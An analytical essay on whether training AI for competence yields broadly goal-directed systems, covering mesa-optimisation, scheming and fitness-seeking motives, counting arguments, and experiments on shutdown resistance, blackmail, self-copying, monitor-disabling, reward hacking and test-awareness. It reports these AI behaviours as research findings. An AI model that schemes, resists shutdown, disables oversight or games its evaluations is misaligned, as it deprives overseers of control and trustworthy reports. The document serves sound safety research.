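Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued in 2023 that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever it feels. Soares reasons that surprises will force changes to any plan for a long task. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must therefore keep finding new routes to the same result, which is how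 he defines wanting it.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 5% chance of an unexpected problem. A system that follows a fixed plan and gives up at the first problem will succeed about 8% of the time. One that finds a way around nine problems in ten will succeed about 78% of the time.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, compares how much initiative different medical problems would demand. Alzheimer's disease might be solved by some simple drug discoveries. Cancer seems likelier to need an AI with a deep understanding of human biology, and curing ageing would seem to need one that is dogged and strategic. The page also mentions a computer security test in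 which OpenAI's o1 model behaved in a "driven" way, although it had been trained to solve puzzles generally, not to hack.

Soares's argument explains well why training on long tasks produces persistence. But a coding assistant that overcomes every obstacle to a repair and then stops also wants something in his sense, even though its agency is limited to that task. The driven behaviour in the security test was also directed at the goal the testers had set.

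Chess engines, Boudry's main example, show that a system can be very good at a narrow task without having broader agency. An engine can reach checkmate from a huge variety of positions against an opponent who is trying to stop it, so by Soares's definition it wants to win, yet it has no wider aim.

In Lande's equation, though, the covariance can't be larger than √(*V*ₚ*V*ₐ). No chess engine has broad agency, so *V*ₐ is zero among chess engines, and the covariance must be zero too. Engines are therefore little help in estimating the covariance among systems that could have wider aims. Language models probably do vary in how broad their agency is, because they can act on the internet and have learned from the writing of ambitious people.

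The step from persistence to broad agency is most plausible when people are among the obstacles. A supervisor who cancels a project prevents its completion just as a broken server does. If a model learned to work around obstacles from thousands of technical failures, and nobody ever cancelled a task during its training, it would have had no chance to learn to treat the two differently. A useful habit would then become resistance to correction. But developers could fill this gap in training by including cancelled tasks and rewarding the model for stopping.

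### Drives that help without matching the task

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a second reason, based on how evolution produced human desires. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on their book's website, the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter before they could understand what winter was. Selection therefore favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. The urge is inefficient, since squirrels in some studies lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide, but it worked well enough to spread.

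Human taste has a similar history. It would have been hard for evolution to build a concept of nutrition into the brain and connect it to appetite, but it was easy to link sweetness to pleasure. Sweet food was usually nourishing in the ancestral environment, so people who liked it did better. When people became clever enough to manufacture sweets, the desire remained, but sweet food was no longer usually nourishing. Birth control is a more striking example because it lets people satisfy desires that evolved through reproduction without reproducing.

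They expect gradient descent to work similarly, strengthening whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. Chatbots that flatter users, even when a user is at risk of psychosis, may already have an impulse like the squirrel's. A more intelligent system with many such impulses might find strange new ways to satisfy them. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* adds that drives help with a task even when they don't match it exactly.

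The analogy is good evidence that selection can produce aims that differ from the selection criterion, but weaker evidence that it can produce broad agency. Selection acted directly on our ancestors' survival, so the human wish to live is a poor example of a by-product. The squirrel's urge is a narrow habit triggered by particular cues. It supports the prediction of odd behaviour in AI, but a collection of odd habits becomes broad agency only if the system also starts to plan around them.

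Gradient descent also acts more directly on behaviour than evolution does. Evolution changes genes, which guide the growth of a brain that then learns for years, while gradient descent changes the weights that produce the behaviour. If a mistaken drive leads to low scores during training, the next adjustments weaken it. This doesn't happen if the drive and the intended goal lead to the same behaviour throughout training, because both then get the same scores.

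Boudry objects to the comparison for a different reason. He thinks people use "goal" to mean two things. An evolved creature has drives that persist in every context and belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to survive. A digital system has narrow targets that depend on the context, and it does nothing until somebody gives it a request. Many current products also combine dozens of specialised models, which start up for a single task and have no lasting identity.

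Boudry cites Séb Krier of Google, who criticised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that AI capabilities must come in a single entity with its own drives. The group replied that researchers at the leading companies talk about AI motivations because it is useful and helps them predict behaviour. Boudry believes this reply misses Krier's point, which was that an individual system's goals may not be coherent enough for it to count as one agent.

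The distinction describes a chess engine or a simple chatbot well. But Boudry calls the targets of digital systems "programmed", and nobody programs targets into a language model's weights. Training reinforces whatever dispositions led to high scores, and these may or may not be as narrow as the task. The coherence that Krier doubts is also a matter of degree, and selection for longer tasks may increase it, because an agent that loses track of its goal partway through won't finish a week-long task.

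### Learned optimisation

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce a planner in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for weights that score well, and it may sometimes find weights that run a search of their own, comparing possible actions by an objective represented inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

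One reason to expect this is that searching can be simpler than memorising. A delivery robot that serves 100 addresses would need 9,900 stored routes to cover every trip from one address to another. With a map and a method for finding short paths, it could work out any of these routes and cope with a closed road. Training on varied tasks might therefore favour models that search.

The objective a model learns needn't match the one its developers scored it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that its developers select for clean floors, but that learns to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In an ordinary room this cleans the floor, but in a room with a potted plant the robot might vacuum up the soil.

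*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies suggesting that training can produce planning that nobody built in, in agents given no explicit model of the world. But an agent that plans can still have bounded agency. The delivery robot's search ends when it arrives, and even the dust collector has a narrow interest. The dust collector's agency becomes broad only if its objective extends beyond the current job, for instance to collecting dust next year. Hubinger and colleagues treat an objective that extends beyond the current round of training as a condition for a model to deceive its trainers, as a schemer would. They didn't establish how often training produces such an objective.

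### What general agents must know

Richens and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its developers wanted one.

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and actions, fixed rules, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made up of subgoals and chooses actions to achieve it. It can be far from perfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance for every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence. They show that an outsider can work out the environment's rules just by watching what the agent chooses when given different goals.

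Suppose a sticky button opens a door 70% of the time, and the outsider doesn't know this figure. The outsider asks the agent to make the door open either on at most *k* of the next 100 presses or on more than *k*, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. If *k* is 20, a competent agent will choose "more than", and if *k* is 95 it will choose "at most". As *k* increases, the agent will switch near 70, so the outsider can use the switching point to estimate how often the button works.

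In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a given result, the error in the outsider's estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

With *P* at 0.7, *δ* at 0.1 and goals of up to 101 subgoals, the estimate must be within about seven percentage points of the true value. Agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model improved as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

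The original theorem covers agents that see the whole state of their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and shows that agents able to achieve a smaller set of goals must also contain a world model. The estimates are less accurate for agents that act partly at random.

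This strongly supports one part of the by-product argument. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a variety of simple tasks could give a system enough knowledge, in principle, to perform tasks nobody trained it to do. For example, an agent trained to manage a company's servers might have to learn what happens when someone suspends its account, and this knowledge would help it keep the account open if it ever had a reason to.

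The theorem doesn't supply the reason. Its agent pursues whatever goal it is given, much like the responsive systems Drexler describes. The proof shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A second theorem shows that agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action can perform perfectly without modelling the environment's rules. Having a world model also doesn't make a system an agent. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would have an excellent world model but no goals in the world.

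### How strongly goal-directed would they be?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) that people use "goal-directed" in several senses. The strongest is maximising expected utility, which means giving every outcome a consistent value and always choosing the action with the best average result. Weaker senses cover systems that behave more purposefully than a simple reflex but don't pursue a consistent goal across all situations. Grace thinks such systems might satisfy the economic reasons for building goal-directed AI.

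A system that repairs its inconsistencies one at a time need not end up with a single consistent goal. Grace illustrates this in answer to the common reply that inconsistent systems waste resources, so they will tend to correct themselves until they become maximisers. Grace's example is a creature whose preferences run in a circle: it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. This removes one conflict, and bananas, oranges and pears now rank level. But the creature still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular.

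Grace's argument weakens the claim that selection for competence must eventually produce a maximiser. It is weaker evidence against broad agency, which needs only some goal that carries over from one task to another. An assistant that preserves its access in some jobs but not in others would be a weak agent in Grace's sense and could still cause trouble. Weaker agency makes it harder to predict what a system will do, including whether it will seek power.

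### Would broad agents seek power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an observer could predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, which is the strong form of agency, though he doubts the argument that optimisation forces systems to become such agents. He treats the agent's goals as random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

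Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to take a choice that leaves open everything another does and more. If the choice extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Staying in operation usually fits this description, because an agent that keeps running can either do nothing, as if it had stopped, or do something else. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth to instrumental convergence.

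The prediction often fails when a choice involves giving up some options to gain others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first action, which raises its chance of success from 5/6 to certainty. An agent that wants only one of the four should take the second, which raises its chance from 1/3 to 1/2. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't tell which action gives it more of the power it would want. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

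Tarsney's assumption about random goals matters even more for AI that people select, because developers don't draw goals at random. He allows that real systems might be averse to power or have values compatible with human ones. His definition also leaves out agents that value all outcomes equally. A bounded coding assistant is nearly indifferent to what happens after its task, so it would have no reason to gather power for later. His results would apply to its behaviour between tasks only if selection for competence produced a lasting goal.

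The results are more predictive when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent with almost any goal would want the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless it already expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would sacrifice much of what it wanted. Where many powers compete, and seeking control is risky and closes off other good options, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do. A coding assistant with access to one company's servers is in this second situation, even if it has acquired goals of its own.

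## Which motives does training favour when several produce the same behaviour?

A coding assistant might repair a program because it wants the program to work, because it wants a high score, or because high scores will keep it in use until it can pursue some other goal. If each motive leads to the same repair, training rewards them all equally. The motives could still lead to different behaviour later, such as when the assistant controls something valuable and nobody is checking its work. Predicting broad agency therefore requires some idea of which motives are likely to survive training.

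### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025. It treats an AI system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*. A pattern can be a goal, a habit or anything else inside the system that influences what it does. The model predicts which patterns will last by tracing the effects of their actions:

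1. A cognitive pattern chooses an action during training.
2. The action has consequences, including a score and an effect on what developers think of the system.
3. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high scores, and developers decide whether to release the system.
4. The patterns that are still strong after release control how the system behaves in use.

A pattern is fit if its own actions give it influence over the released system. High reward usually helps, but a pattern that gets high reward but alarms the safety testers might never reach customers.

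Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a coding agent with two sources of reward:

reward = score for passing tests + reward model's score

The tests check whether the code works, and the reward model is a second AI system that predicts how well people would rate the result. Mallen describes three kinds of motive that could earn close to the maximum in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026):

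- A **fitness-seeker** wants influence over the released system, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. It writes good code when that is the best way to score well, and cheats when cheating works better.
- A **schemer** has a long-term goal that power would help it achieve. It seeks high scores because it needs to get through training before it can gain that power.
- A **mixture of habits**, which Mallen calls a kludge, doesn't aim at selection at all. It has picked up various aims that raised its score in training, such as writing a test's expected answer directly into the code or telling users what they want to hear.

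An agent that wants to do the task as asked is as fit as one that only wants a high score, except when the score fails to reward what the developers meant. Suppose 5% of bugs come with a faulty test that rejects the correct repair. An agent that insists on correct repairs passes 95% of the time, while one that writes whatever passes could succeed every time. If training worked like repeated filtering, the odds of the second motive would grow tenfold in about 45 rounds. If only 0.5% of bugs had faulty tests, it would take about 460 rounds. The reward model can cause the same problem if it scores a confident summary higher than an honest admission that the repair is incomplete.

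Outside such cases, observers may have no way to tell the motives apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model typically behaves the same as one that wants what the developer wants, so testers need situations in which the grader would reward something else. The same model might also have different motives in different contexts, relying on rough cues about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasoning explicitly about graders when a task resembles its training tasks.

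### Does the number of possible goals matter?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an earlier version of this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that some patterns, including organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. He argued that once AI systems understand the world well enough, any that seek influence will also score well in training, because performing well is a way to gain influence. He thought the same could happen if engineers improved an automated company by trial and error.

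He expected influence-seeking systems to be useful and look harmless for as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. In a crisis that made recovery impossible, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, the systems would have less reason to keep cooperating. He didn't know how often training would produce them, but it worried him that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas developers intend a specific one.

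*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines in detail the argument that many different goals could lead a system to behave well in training. A system that wanted to prove theorems for ever and one that wanted to cover the Moon in statues would both have reason to behave well if that were the best route to power. A system that wasn't scheming in this way would need a much more specific goal to score equally well. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model trained in the ordinary way on long, varied, real-world tasks, if it is somewhat better than human, consistently pursues goals and understands its own situation.

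Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the examples can give any of those sums for each remaining pair, so almost every function that fits gets most of the remaining pairs wrong. The network nevertheless learned to add pairs it hadn't seen.

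Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so training could in principle find them too. Because ordinary training finds the good ones instead, the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to which one training will reach. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

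They blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is

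- 1/3 if you choose its two endpoints at random,
- 1/2 if you choose its distance from the centre at random, or
- 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random.

Similarly, treating all goals as equally likely gives a different answer from treating all settings of a network's weights as equally likely. The post's author compares this with biology in the comments. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution can easily favour legs.

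Defenders of counting arguments reply that the addition example counts the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on learned optimisation, argues for counting programs rather than functions. A short program for addition leaves plenty of space for material that doesn't affect the answer, so it has many more versions than a table of arbitrary wrong answers, which takes up most of the space. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will learn to add. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, adds that a schemer also gives correct answers in training, whatever its goal.

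Carlsmith responded that the addition result shows that training favours some functions over others, but not whether it favours schemers over non-schemers. He compared this to guessing where Bob ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes shouldn't be confident that he avoided Chinese food, and learning that he recently chose golf over the town's many cinemas wouldn't change that much. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count.

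Belrose and Pope are right that we can't infer a high probability of scheming just from the number of possible schemers. But refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. That would require evidence that training disfavours scheming.

Scheming seems to require long chains of if-then reasoning, which they think are hard to implement in a neural network. It also seems to require a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend to learn functions that change smoothly. They doubt, too, that a network contains a separate goal that training could swap for another. They think an AI learns habits that depend on context, and that a "goal" is a way of describing the resulting behaviour.

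A system with an explicit internal objective might still not scheme. Belrose and Pope imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a second program rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that exploit quirks of the rating program, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating. It wouldn't make the software blackmail the hospital's managers. This example is a good reason to doubt that internal search is enough to produce a schemer. It applies less well to an agent whose training rewards results in changing environments, because that agent has to keep pursuing its objective when familiar plans fail.

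### What decides between equally fit motives?

Sometimes two motives produce the same behaviour only because of how the training tasks are set up, and developers can easily change the tasks to separate them. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, mentioned in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, an agent learned to play a video game in which it was supposed to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. This is encouraging, but the agent did not know it was in training. A schemer that did know would go for the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin would not distinguish it from an agent that wanted the coin.

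When the tasks can't break the tie, pretraining may. This is the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, and Belrose and Pope point out that such training resembles Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence. In simplified form, for two motives A and B:

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp((reward for A − reward for B)/*β*)

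Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose pretraining makes a helpful assistant 20 times as likely as a schemer. If both earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 20 to 1. If the schemer earns 0.1 more and *β* is 0.05, they fall to about 2.7 to 1. The formula strictly applies to a model's responses, so applying it to motives is only an approximation. It also can't say what the starting odds are. The human writing behind Drexler's mimicry channel includes both conscientious professionals and ambitious liars.

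Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures of habits. Training can strengthen a single goal on every task, but it strengthens a habit such as cheating on coding tests only when the model is coding. Schemers might have a further advantage because they can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small, because any highly capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values to understand the world. A schemer's simpler goal would therefore simplify only the part of the model that connects one of its concepts to its motives.

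Selection for speed works against schemers, because a schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to escape or defect. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, though he allows that both could be too small to matter. Mallen adds that during training the schemer always concludes that it should score well. Since the extra reasoning never changes what the system does, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

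The order of events in training could matter as much as any of these. Before a model understands that it is in training, pursuing a long-term goal will often reduce its reward, and training will weaken the goal. Once the model understands its situation, the same goal gives it a reason to score well. Christiano was somewhat reassured because training modifies successful systems gradually and might produce ones that do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if they still understand the intended goal imperfectly at that point, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve their scores as much as a slightly better understanding would.

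*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) provides some evidence that order matters. Researchers first gave a model traits that might lead to scheming, without showing it examples of scheming. The model then behaved differently depending on whether it believed it was being supervised. Its apparent motive was often to avoid being shut down so that it could keep helping users. Further reinforcement learning widened the difference, although the reward did not favour scheming. Training that is neutral about a motive can therefore strengthen it if it is already there. However, the researchers worded their requests partly to bring out as much of this behaviour as possible, so the experiment can't show how often such traits arise without help.

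These considerations make schemers less likely than the number of possible goals would suggest. They don't similarly count against fitness-seekers, which have a simple goal and need little extra reasoning. Mixtures of habits are also plausible, especially if training is short or varied enough that no single aim comes to dominate.

### Why are fitness-seekers less dangerous than schemers?

Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) that fitness-seekers are often easy to satisfy, since a company can give a system a high score without giving up anything important, and that their selfishness makes it harder for them to cooperate with each other. A reward-seeker asked to monitor another copy of itself would report that copy for misbehaving if the report earned reward, whereas a schemer might protect the copy because they share a long-term goal.

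Finally, many fitness-seekers are easy to notice. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in a sealed-off environment. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. A reward-seeker that believes it should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, because it cares only about the current *episode* (the set of actions that share a reward).

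How much a fitness-seeker could do depends on how far ahead it looks. Some might care only about the *return* on their current action, which is the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

return = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the next one, and *γ* is between 0 and 1. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, such a system behaves just like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. But it would be less dangerous, because taking over the world with a single action would be nearly impossible. At the other extreme, a system might treat its whole period of use as a single episode, and seizing control could then be its best way to secure a high reward.

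An *influence-seeker* is the most dangerous kind. It aims to have its own way of thinking control the released system, and will give up reward to achieve this. In an honest test, it would avoid anything that might get it removed. Mallen distinguishes it from a schemer mainly by how far ahead it looks. An influence-seeker aims to last through the current round of selection or period of use, while a schemer may look decades ahead.

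Fitness-seekers could also cause serious harm without wanting power. They do well only on what people can check, so they might produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. Because small rewards would satisfy them, hostile people or other AI systems could manipulate them by offering such rewards. Mallen expects them to try to take control themselves only if they become so capable that this is the most reliable way to get what they want. He describes his analysis as speculative, and it relies on idealised motives that real systems would probably have only in part.

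### Can motives change after release?

Mallen has since said that the behavioural selection model's most important omission is reflection. A system that thinks at length about its goals may change them, and he believes this could be the main source of AI motives. He compares it with human culture, which explains much of what people want even though their basic drives evolved long before it.

Mallen expects fitness-seeking to be especially unstable. A system that mostly wants reward now but also has a weak long-term goal may, on reflection, come to favour the long-term goal, because wanting immediate reward gives it little reason to preserve that desire. Reward is also a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. For example, a system that gained complete control of its own scoring would have to decide what it wanted next.

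The new goal might then spread from one running copy to others through shared memory or further training, so even a rare change might eventually affect many copies. Mallen's example of a stray trait spreading this way is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Today's systems tend to become confused over very long tasks, which limits this kind of development for now. But if they get better at remembering and working together, the motives that training favours will be a less reliable guide to how they behave after months of use.

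### Which motives amount to broad agency?

| Motive | What the system wants | Likely response to an honest test | Broad agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task as asked | The result its user intended | Refuses to misbehave | No |
| Mixture of habits | Various things that raised its score in training | Depends on which habits the test triggers | Usually not |
| Reward-seeking | A high score on the current episode | Takes the reward | Partly |
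| Influence-seeking | Control over the released system's behaviour | Hides its motive to avoid removal | Yes |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that power would help it achieve | Hides its motive to avoid removal | Yes |

Schemers and influence-seekers clearly have broad agency, because their goals carry over from one task to the next and give them reasons to resist correction. A mixture of habits can have it too, like the assistant that keeps restoring its revoked access. Most bad habits, such as flattery, don't amount to broad agency because the system doesn't plan around them.

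Reward-seekers are harder to classify. They have a goal of their own in every task and may break the task's limits to achieve it, for example by tampering with the scoring. That goes beyond bounded agency, but a reward-seeker with short episodes has no reason to plan beyond the current one. Its agency becomes fully broad if it comes to see its episodes as long, or if it adopts a more lasting goal through reflection.

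## What do experiments and incidents show so far?

To find out whether selection for a narrow task produces broad agency, researchers would ideally make two copies of one model and train them differently. One copy would earn high scores for repairing software. The other would get the same amount of training, but its scores would have nothing to do with its work. Researchers would then give both copies unrelated tasks that offered chances to seek unneeded access or resist a correction. In simplified form:

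effect of selection = change in the selected copy − change in the comparison copy

Suppose the original model keeps access it doesn't need in 2% of unrelated tasks. After training, the selected copy does so in 9% and the comparison copy in 4%. Two points of the selected copy's seven-point rise come from further training of any kind, so selection accounts for the other five.

The closest studies have only part of this design. Incidents have none of it, because they show what a system did but not how it would have behaved after different training. That leaves room for several explanations, which predict different things:

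| Explanation | What it predicts about the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Selection | It becomes more common as training goes on, and rarer if training stops rewarding it |
| Imitation of human writing | It changes with the stories and characters in the training text |
| A badly set-up test | It mostly disappears once the task is possible and the rules are clear |
| Plain pursuit of the assigned goal | It stops when the task is finished or cancelled |

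More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. For example, a model might learn deception from novels, and training might then strengthen it.

### Does a narrow score change behaviour elsewhere?

Anthropic published some of the most direct evidence in November 2025. Its study found that reward hacking in production training, the kind used for its commercial models, led to other misbehaviour. This is roughly what the by-product argument predicts, since the training rewarded a narrow form of cheating and the model changed more widely.

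This could happen in at least two ways. A model that learns to cheat might acquire a goal that cheating serves, or it might learn to act like the sort of character who cheats and keep acting that way in other settings. It is hard to tell these apart with a single test. A model with a lasting goal should return to the same outcome by different routes, as when the coding assistant restores access that its user has revoked. The study is therefore good evidence that misbehaviour can spread beyond what training rewarded, but weaker evidence that broad agency spreads in the same way.

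Misbehaviour can also spread without selection by score. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, after which the models began to act harmfully or deceptively in other areas too. The researchers supplied the bad examples themselves, so the models only had to imitate them. Kaczér and colleagues found that a penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced this effect but also lowered performance. A breeder faces a similar trade-off when an unwanted trait is correlated with a wanted one.

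### Competing for customers, voters and attention

El and Zou's experiment tested selection by an audience. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to produce the version that most of them chose. In a second method, the models also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

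El and Zou then gave the models 1,024 new products, as many new candidates and as many new news stories, and had GPT-4o check the results for harmful content. Such content had increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the instructions told the models to be truthful. Some of the results were:

| Model and type of harm | Before training | After training on audience choices | After also learning to predict opinions |
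|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, disinformation in elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Llama, disinformation on social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The absolute increases are smaller than the percentages suggest. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was an increase from roughly 9 to 15 misleading pitches in 1,024. That version of Qwen won only 50.08% of its contests against the original model, so the extra misrepresentation can't have helped it much. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. El and Zou mainly compare the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from further training of any kind. Comparing them with a version trained on randomly chosen texts would show how much.

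The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This makes the experiment a plausible small-scale version of market selection, and it supports the claim that selecting for sales or attention can produce dishonesty that nobody asked for. But El and Zou measured only the kinds of text that the models had learned to write. Inventing a silicone watch case to sell a product doesn't show that a model wants anything, in that task or any other, so the study is not evidence of broad agency.

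In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid against each other for a client's work, each with private information about its own costs and abilities. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Its weights stayed the same, so the process is closer to a company revising a system prompt than to training.

In Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment, deception was common before agents revised their strategies. When six models made a single bid, with no revision and no instruction about deception, each told at least one falsehood in at least 84% of its sessions, so selection can't have created the habit. Revision did make deceptive agents more successful. Where the rules allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it rewrote its strategy, and it also made more false claims. Ying and colleagues conclude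 that deception emerged spontaneously as a stable strategy, but it was already common, and one revision per agent is too few to show that a strategy is stable. More worryingly, deceptive strategies carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than honest ones did. If that holds more widely, developers who reuse whatever instructions work best could spread deception from one product to another.

### Do models resist being switched off?

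Resisting shutdown is closer to broad agency than making a dishonest sales pitch is. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several experiments on it. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from different companies in a simulated office. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to company email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways to achieve the model's goal, and Anthropic reported no such behaviour in real use.

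Palisade Research, an independent group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in only 7. So much of its resistance seems to have come from uncertainty about whether finishing the problems or shutting down mattered more. That explanation doesn't work as well for xAI's Grok 4, which still interfered in about 90% of runs after Palisade strengthened the instruction.

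Claude and Gemini models almost always complied in the first trials. The differences between companies are hard to explain by instrumental convergence alone, because all the models faced the same task and had the same reason to stay switched on. They are also hard to explain by imitation alone, if the companies trained their models on broadly similar human writing. Palisade suspects that reinforcement learning on maths and coding contributes, because it rewards correct final answers and may teach models to work around obstacles. We would expect this mechanism from Soares's argument about long tasks. Testing one model before and after such training would show whether Palisade is right.

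Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, found weaker signs of the same behaviour in OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Researchers gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find evidence that a new model would soon replace it. o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, but in less than 1% without the strong wording. Chin notes that Apollo meant to test what o1 could do, not how it would usually behave.

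Most of these results show models with bounded agency ignoring limits to protect a task that someone had given them, and clearer instructions often stopped them. Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when researchers told them they would never run again, which is harder to explain as protecting a task. Either a wish to survive or imitation of the many stories in which a machine faces destruction would produce this result.

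### When models recognise a test

Such tests become less informative if models realise that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run. If a model misbehaved in 10% of the cases it thought were real and never in those it recognised as tests, that rise in awareness would reduce the misbehaviour testers saw from 9.8% of cases to 7.9%. The measured rate would fall by about a fifth even though the model was no better behaved.

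Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. In Anthropic's office test, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, awareness can reduce visible scheming without changing a model's underlying aims. The OpenAI and Apollo study relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and the researchers warned that training that makes this reasoning less transparent could hide misalignment.

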